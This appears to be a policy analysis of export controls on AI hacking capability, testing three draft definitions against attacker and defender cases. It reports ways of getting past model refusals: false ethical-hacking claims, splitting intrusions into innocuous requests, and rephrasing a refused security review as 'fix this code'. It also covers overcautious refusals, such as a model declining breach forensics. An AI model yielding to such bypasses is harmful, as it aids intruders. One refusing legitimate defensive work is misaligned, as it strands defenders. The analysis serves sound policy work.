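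It is hard to tell how much chip controls have widened the gap. China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, against 72% for the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yet its best models are only months behind, perhaps because progress doesn't depend on computing power alone. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on an exploit benchmark, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which used the same base model. Training an existing base model further also takes computing power, but usually less than building a new one.

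The indirect route is also very broad. A Chinese antivirus company that trains a large model in Malaysia counts toward the same limit as a contractor for military hackers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. A hardware control may therefore need exemptions based on purpose, even if it needs no definition of hacking.

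### Keeping the threshold current

A rule based on today's gap soon goes out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. Export controls usually change much more slowly. After deciding not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS took 18 months to remove the rule's control-list entry for model weights, about three times as long as open models need to catch up.

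A scheduled review requires officials to look at the evidence, but the control stays in place if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the control unless they renew it. US export law already has such a clause for 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. Entries in it lapse after a year unless BIS extends or replaces them. A year is too long for a capability that spreads in six months. A drafter could instead require a review every three months and have the control expire after six, allowing officials to renew it only if they publish evidence that the capability is still scarce.

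Officials should decide whether to remove a control by testing the open model themselves, not by relying on developers' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. American companies, for their part, are tempted to exaggerate a foreign rival's abilities to get the controls on their own products lifted. Officials should therefore give the open model the same hidden tasks, budget and number of attempts that they gave the controlled one. Relying on public benchmarks might lead them to lift a control several months too early.

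Regulators could also lift the control in stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. On Anthropic's exploit test, however, GLM-5.3 nearly equaled Mythos Preview. Given these results, a regulator might stop controlling exploit writing at the level of Mythos Preview but keep controlling agents that can carry out a whole intrusion.

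In the United States, CAISI could do the measuring and BIS could make the decisions. BIS would give written reasons and accept evidence from companies and researchers. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, so a quarterly review seems feasible. Since CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, results from the UK institute would be a useful outside check. The NSA could add what it knows about attackers' use of open models, though the public could not verify that information.

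A developer can keep its own safeguards after a license requirement ends. In Anthropic's tests, the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against its protected Claude models. Those safeguards still stop attackers who lack the skill or hardware to run an open model themselves.

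## Testing a draft definition on concrete cases

A drafter can find many faults in a definition by applying it to particular people and tools before anyone has to comply with it. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned about most of its hard cases from commenters, after publishing its wording. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress the June order was a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. But in November the government was still withholding its framework. The definition tested here is therefore only an illustration; no government has proposed it.

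### Proposals for a control-list entry

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US control-list entry for model weights, 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. It did not describe anything a model could do. BIS has since rescinded the entry, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the legal authority behind it is intact, so BIS could write another.

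The quickest way to do that is probably 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. BIS describes each 0Y521 item in a supplement to the control list, which it amends through the Federal Register. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* described the category's appeal to BIS as "control first, ponder later". The category has separate codes for software and technology, so BIS would have to decide whether a model is software or technology.

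According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, an export control on technology covers only information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. It usually doesn't cover basic learning algorithms because they have so many uses, and it might not cover a general coding model for the same reason. Software can be listed either by its technical parameters or because it was "specially designed" for a listed item. SIPRI suggests that Wassenaar members or the EU add entries with parameters for specific sensitive AI technologies. Its example is facial recognition, but the approach also suits hacking agents.

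Other proposals don't describe a capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would have frontier AI law target large developers instead of models or uses, though not as the only form of regulation. Applied to hacking, such a law would miss a small firm that sells powerful scaffolding for someone else's model. Rosenquist, in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, raises the possibility of an "N-1" rule that would apply only to the latest models. Like a threshold based on leaderboard rank, this rule would always cover some models, even if the newest ones were harmless.

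A drafter also has to decide whether an ability is enough to trigger the control, or whether the model must add to what attackers can already get. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that requiring an addition keeps controls rare but means officials must know what is available worldwide. Testing only for ability is much easier, and Hoefer worries that agencies will drift toward it for that reason alone. The illustration tests only for ability, so it would need a separate review to remove abilities that have become common.

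### A first draft

The first draft turns the threshold suggested earlier, 40 programs with ten attempts at each, into a control with exemptions.

| Part of the definition | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Thing controlled | An AI agent specially designed to write exploits |
| Task | Writing an exploit that gains access the program should have refused |
| Target | 40 named programs with every patch released by a stated date and standard protections switched on |
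| Attempts and cost | Up to ten attempts at each program and $200 in computing per attempt |
| Success rate | At least 20 of the 40 programs |
| What needs a license | Giving a foreign person the agent or remote access to it |
| Exempt purposes | Vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| Exempt users | Companies on a published trusted list, and their employees |

A full test would cost at most $80,000 in computing (40 × 10 × $200). Enforcing the words "remote access" in the United States might require new legislation.

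In the next table, "caught" means the supplier needs a license and "missed" means it doesn't. A good definition catches attackers but not defenders. The defender in the first six rows is a private company in Germany that is not on the trusted list. It uses a general coding agent to scan and patch, and a purpose-built exploit agent for the other tasks. Both agents pass the test.

| Case | Should be | First draft | Words responsible |
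| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning one's own code | Missed | Missed | "Specially designed": a general agent does the scanning |
| Proving a flaw with a test exploit | Missed | Unclear | "Vulnerability disclosure": a company testing its own code may have nobody to disclose the flaw to |
| Authorized penetration testing | Missed | Caught | "Write exploits", with no exemption for the owner's permission |
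| Reporting a flaw across borders | Missed | Missed | "The agent or remote access to it": a report is neither |
| Incident response with malware analysis | Missed | Missed | "Cyber incident response" |
| Patching | Missed | Missed | "Specially designed": a general agent writes the patch |
| A foreign attacker uses a general coding agent that nobody trained for hacking | Caught | Missed | "Specially designed" |
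| A foreign attacker rents a weak model and adds strong scaffolding | Caught | Missed | "AI agent": the developer supplied only a model |
| A foreign attacker splits an intrusion into innocent-looking requests to a general agent | Caught | Missed | "Specially designed": the agent needs no license, whatever the requests |
| A penetration tester at a British firm works for an American bank on the trusted list | Missed | Caught | "Their employees": the tester is a contractor |

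The draft would require licenses for both penetration testers but not for any of the three attackers. It would still prevent a foreign criminal from simply buying a purpose-built exploit agent from an American company. But a developer could avoid the control by selling the same ability as part of a general product. SIPRI also notes that governments already disagree about what "specially designed" means.

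The British tester's problem comes from a real exemption. The letter that eased the June order exempted "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). This covers a listed bank's own foreign staff, but not the staff of an unlisted firm that the bank hires.

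The draft handles the cross-border bug report well because it controls agents, not what they write. An American researcher can send a German vendor both the exploit and an explanation of it, which the 2015 proposal would have made difficult.

### A second draft: any model that passes

The obvious repair is to drop "specially designed" and test what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. The second draft changes three parts of the definition:

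- The thing controlled becomes any AI model that passes the test with the best scaffolding the testers can find.
- A license is now necessary to give a foreign person the model or remote access to it.
- The exempt purposes now include penetration testing that the system's owner has authorized.

This catches the general coding agent and exempts both penetration testers. It also makes the weak model a closer case, because a modest improvement in scaffolding can take it over the threshold. Suppose the model succeeds on 3% of its attempts with simple scaffolding and on 7% with better scaffolding. If the attempts are independent, it should break about 11 of the 40 programs with the simple scaffolding and about 21 with the better scaffolding.

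The result remains unclear because the testers may not find scaffolding as good as the attacker's, especially if the attacker writes it a year later. If the control ends once a downloadable model passes, a more thorough search for scaffolding may also end it early, because better scaffolding helps open-weight models too.

The second draft also gives the wrong result in two cases that the first draft handled correctly. The German company now needs a license to scan or patch its own code, because it uses a controlled model and neither activity is exempt. The Canadian lawyer needs one to draft a contract for the same reason. Exempting scanning and patching would help the company but not the lawyer, and no list of exempt purposes could include everything people do with a general model. The second draft therefore has the same main problem as the June order, even though it has a public test and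 the order had none.

The attacker who splits up the work now needs a license, but can claim to be an authorized penetration tester, and the draft does not say who checks that claim. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers have gotten past models' refusals by saying they were in ethical hacking competitions or by opening new sessions partway through a task.

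### A third draft: the exploit work

The third draft keeps the same test but licenses only the dangerous part of what a model does.

| Part of the definition | Third draft |
| --- | --- |
| What needs a license | Giving a foreign person the model's weights, or remote access without a block on writing exploits and attacking live systems |
| Standard for the block | It passes a government test and takes an account's whole activity into account |
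| Exempt purposes | Work on one's own or open-source code, work on systems whose owners have confirmed permission, vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| Exempt users | Anyone whose identity and work the developer has verified |

The developer may lift the block without a license if the purpose is exempt and the user is verified. The lawyer can then use the model again, and so can the German company when it scans its code. Anthropic already separates these functions to some extent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that enterprise customers outside Anthropic's verification program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks fixes.

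The British tester qualifies once the firm has passed the developer's checks and the bank has confirmed its permission. The tester's nationality and employer no longer determine whether they qualify. But BIS would probably want to exclude some foreign governments, as License Exception ACE does, and the developer would then have to find out who controls its customers.

The standard for the block matters because no filter stops everything. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a developer is probably the exporter of whatever its closed model writes. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the developer could still be liable if a user had tricked the model. The article says a rule that allows no failures is probably unachievable and recommends stricter compliance only for the most sensitive technologies. A developer penalized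 for every failure would have good reason to block far more than exploits.

| Case | Second draft | Third draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning one's own code | Caught: "remote access" | Missed: the block covers only exploits and live attacks |
| Proving a flaw with a test exploit | Unclear: "vulnerability disclosure" | Missed: "one's own or open-source code", once the company is verified |
| Authorized penetration testing | Missed: "the system's owner has authorized" | Missed: "owners have confirmed permission" |
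| Reporting a flaw across borders | Missed: a report is not a model | Missed: a report is neither weights nor access |
| Incident response with malware analysis | Missed: "cyber incident response" | Unclear: "verified" |
| Patching | Caught: "remote access" | Unclear: "writing exploits" |
| General coding agent | Caught: "any AI model" | Caught, but only for exploits and live attacks |
| Weak model with strong scaffolding | Unclear: "the best scaffolding the testers can find" | Unclear, for the same words |
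| Attacker who splits up the work | Unclear: "authorized", with nobody checking | Unclear: "an account's whole activity" |
| Penetration tester at a foreign firm | Missed: "the system's owner has authorized" | Missed: "owners have confirmed permission" |

The third draft gets no case plainly wrong, but it creates new doubts about patching and incident response. The patching problem started the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who helped renegotiate the intrusion software control, read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues". They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps,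 turned its output into scripts that test the patches.

A script that tests a patch can also be an exploit. If the flaw lets anyone log in without a password, the natural test is to try doing so, which works on the old program and fails on the patched one. A test for a memory flaw may only have to crash the old program, and a crash doesn't give the tester access to anything. A fourth draft could therefore exempt tests that stop at a crash, but it couldn't exempt every test of a login flaw.

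Moussouris concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier fit that conclusion. An Anthropic help page also warns that a weaker model will often answer when people use Fable for routine cybersecurity tasks. Moussouris was also right that the request was defensive, though an attacker could type the same three words about stolen code.

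Incident response is an unclear case because a victim may not have completed the developer's checks when the break-in happens. In July 2026, the main cloud model that Hugging Face used refused to analyze forensic data during a breach, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. That refusal was company policy, but the third draft would legally require many such refusals. A regulator could require provisional approval within an hour for a victim who can prove control of the affected network, though an intruder who has taken over the network might pass the same check.

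Verification also leaves some people out. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris predicts that most of the organizations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. The third draft would unblock a well-run German company but could still block a volunteer maintainer doing the same work.

### Cases that wording cannot settle

Rewording the definition settles several of the cases without requiring the regulator to know who the user is. The bug report is not controlled if the rule covers agents or models but not reports. The general coding agent is controlled once "specially designed" is removed. Scanning is not controlled if the rule separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, although in practice a filter may still fail to distinguish the two.

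A test exploit is different, because a PHP maintainer and the firewall intruder could send the same request about the same public code, and neither needs anyone's consent at that stage. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know something about the user, such as whether they have a record of reporting flaws responsibly.

Whether a penetration test is legitimate depends on the target's consent, and where the testing firm is based matters little. A British or American firm can legitimately test a bank's systems with the bank's permission, but is breaking in without it. A rule can require the system's owner to confirm permission, but the developer still has to check that the person confirming it is authorized to act for the owner.

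An attacker who splits up the work is even harder to handle. Reviewing the whole account helps if every piece goes through it, but the attacker can use several accounts or combine several companies' models. Then no single developer has all the evidence, and a rule would have to let companies share information about suspicious users while protecting honest customers' data.

The case of the weak model with strong scaffolding remains unclear for a different reason. The regulator can decide whether the combination is dangerous without knowing the user's intentions, but the scaffolding that needs testing may not exist yet. Repeating the test as new scaffolding appears would help more than rewriting the definition.

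### A checklist for drafts and rules in force

Some of the faults in this table show up on paper, while others appear only after people have started using the rule.

| Fault | Sign | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wording covers ordinary security work | The clarifying FAQ grows longer than the rule | Put the FAQ's exceptions into the rule itself |
| A block is too broad | Legitimate users make up most refusals | Measure how many legitimate requests it refuses, and verify more users |
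| The rule names a product instead of an ability | Cheaper models can do whatever prompted the control | Give every model the same test |
| Words about purpose let capable products escape | Developers change their advertising but not their products | Test what the product can do |
| The threshold is vague | Two competent testers reach opposite results | Fix the targets, tools, attempts and budget |
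| The threshold is out of date | A downloadable model passes the test | Review the control, and let it expire unless officials renew it |
| Test results have no stated consequence | Officials can give a score but not say what follows from it | Publish which results lead to which restrictions |
| An exemption relies on users' honesty | Attackers' chat logs contain the same claims that defenders make | Have the target's owner confirm permission |
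| An exemption favors large organizations | Few small firms or volunteer maintainers have approval | Accept other evidence of good work, or offer scanning as a service |
| Approval is too slow | Responders switch to another model during a break-in | Approve users in advance, with a provisional route for victims |
| Suppliers cannot apply the rule | A supplier shuts out everyone in order to comply | Base the rule on facts that a supplier can check |

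Because most requests are harmless, legitimate users can make up a high share of refusals even when a filter is well made. Comparing two versions of a filter is more informative than measuring that share. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. If both claims are right and users made similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.
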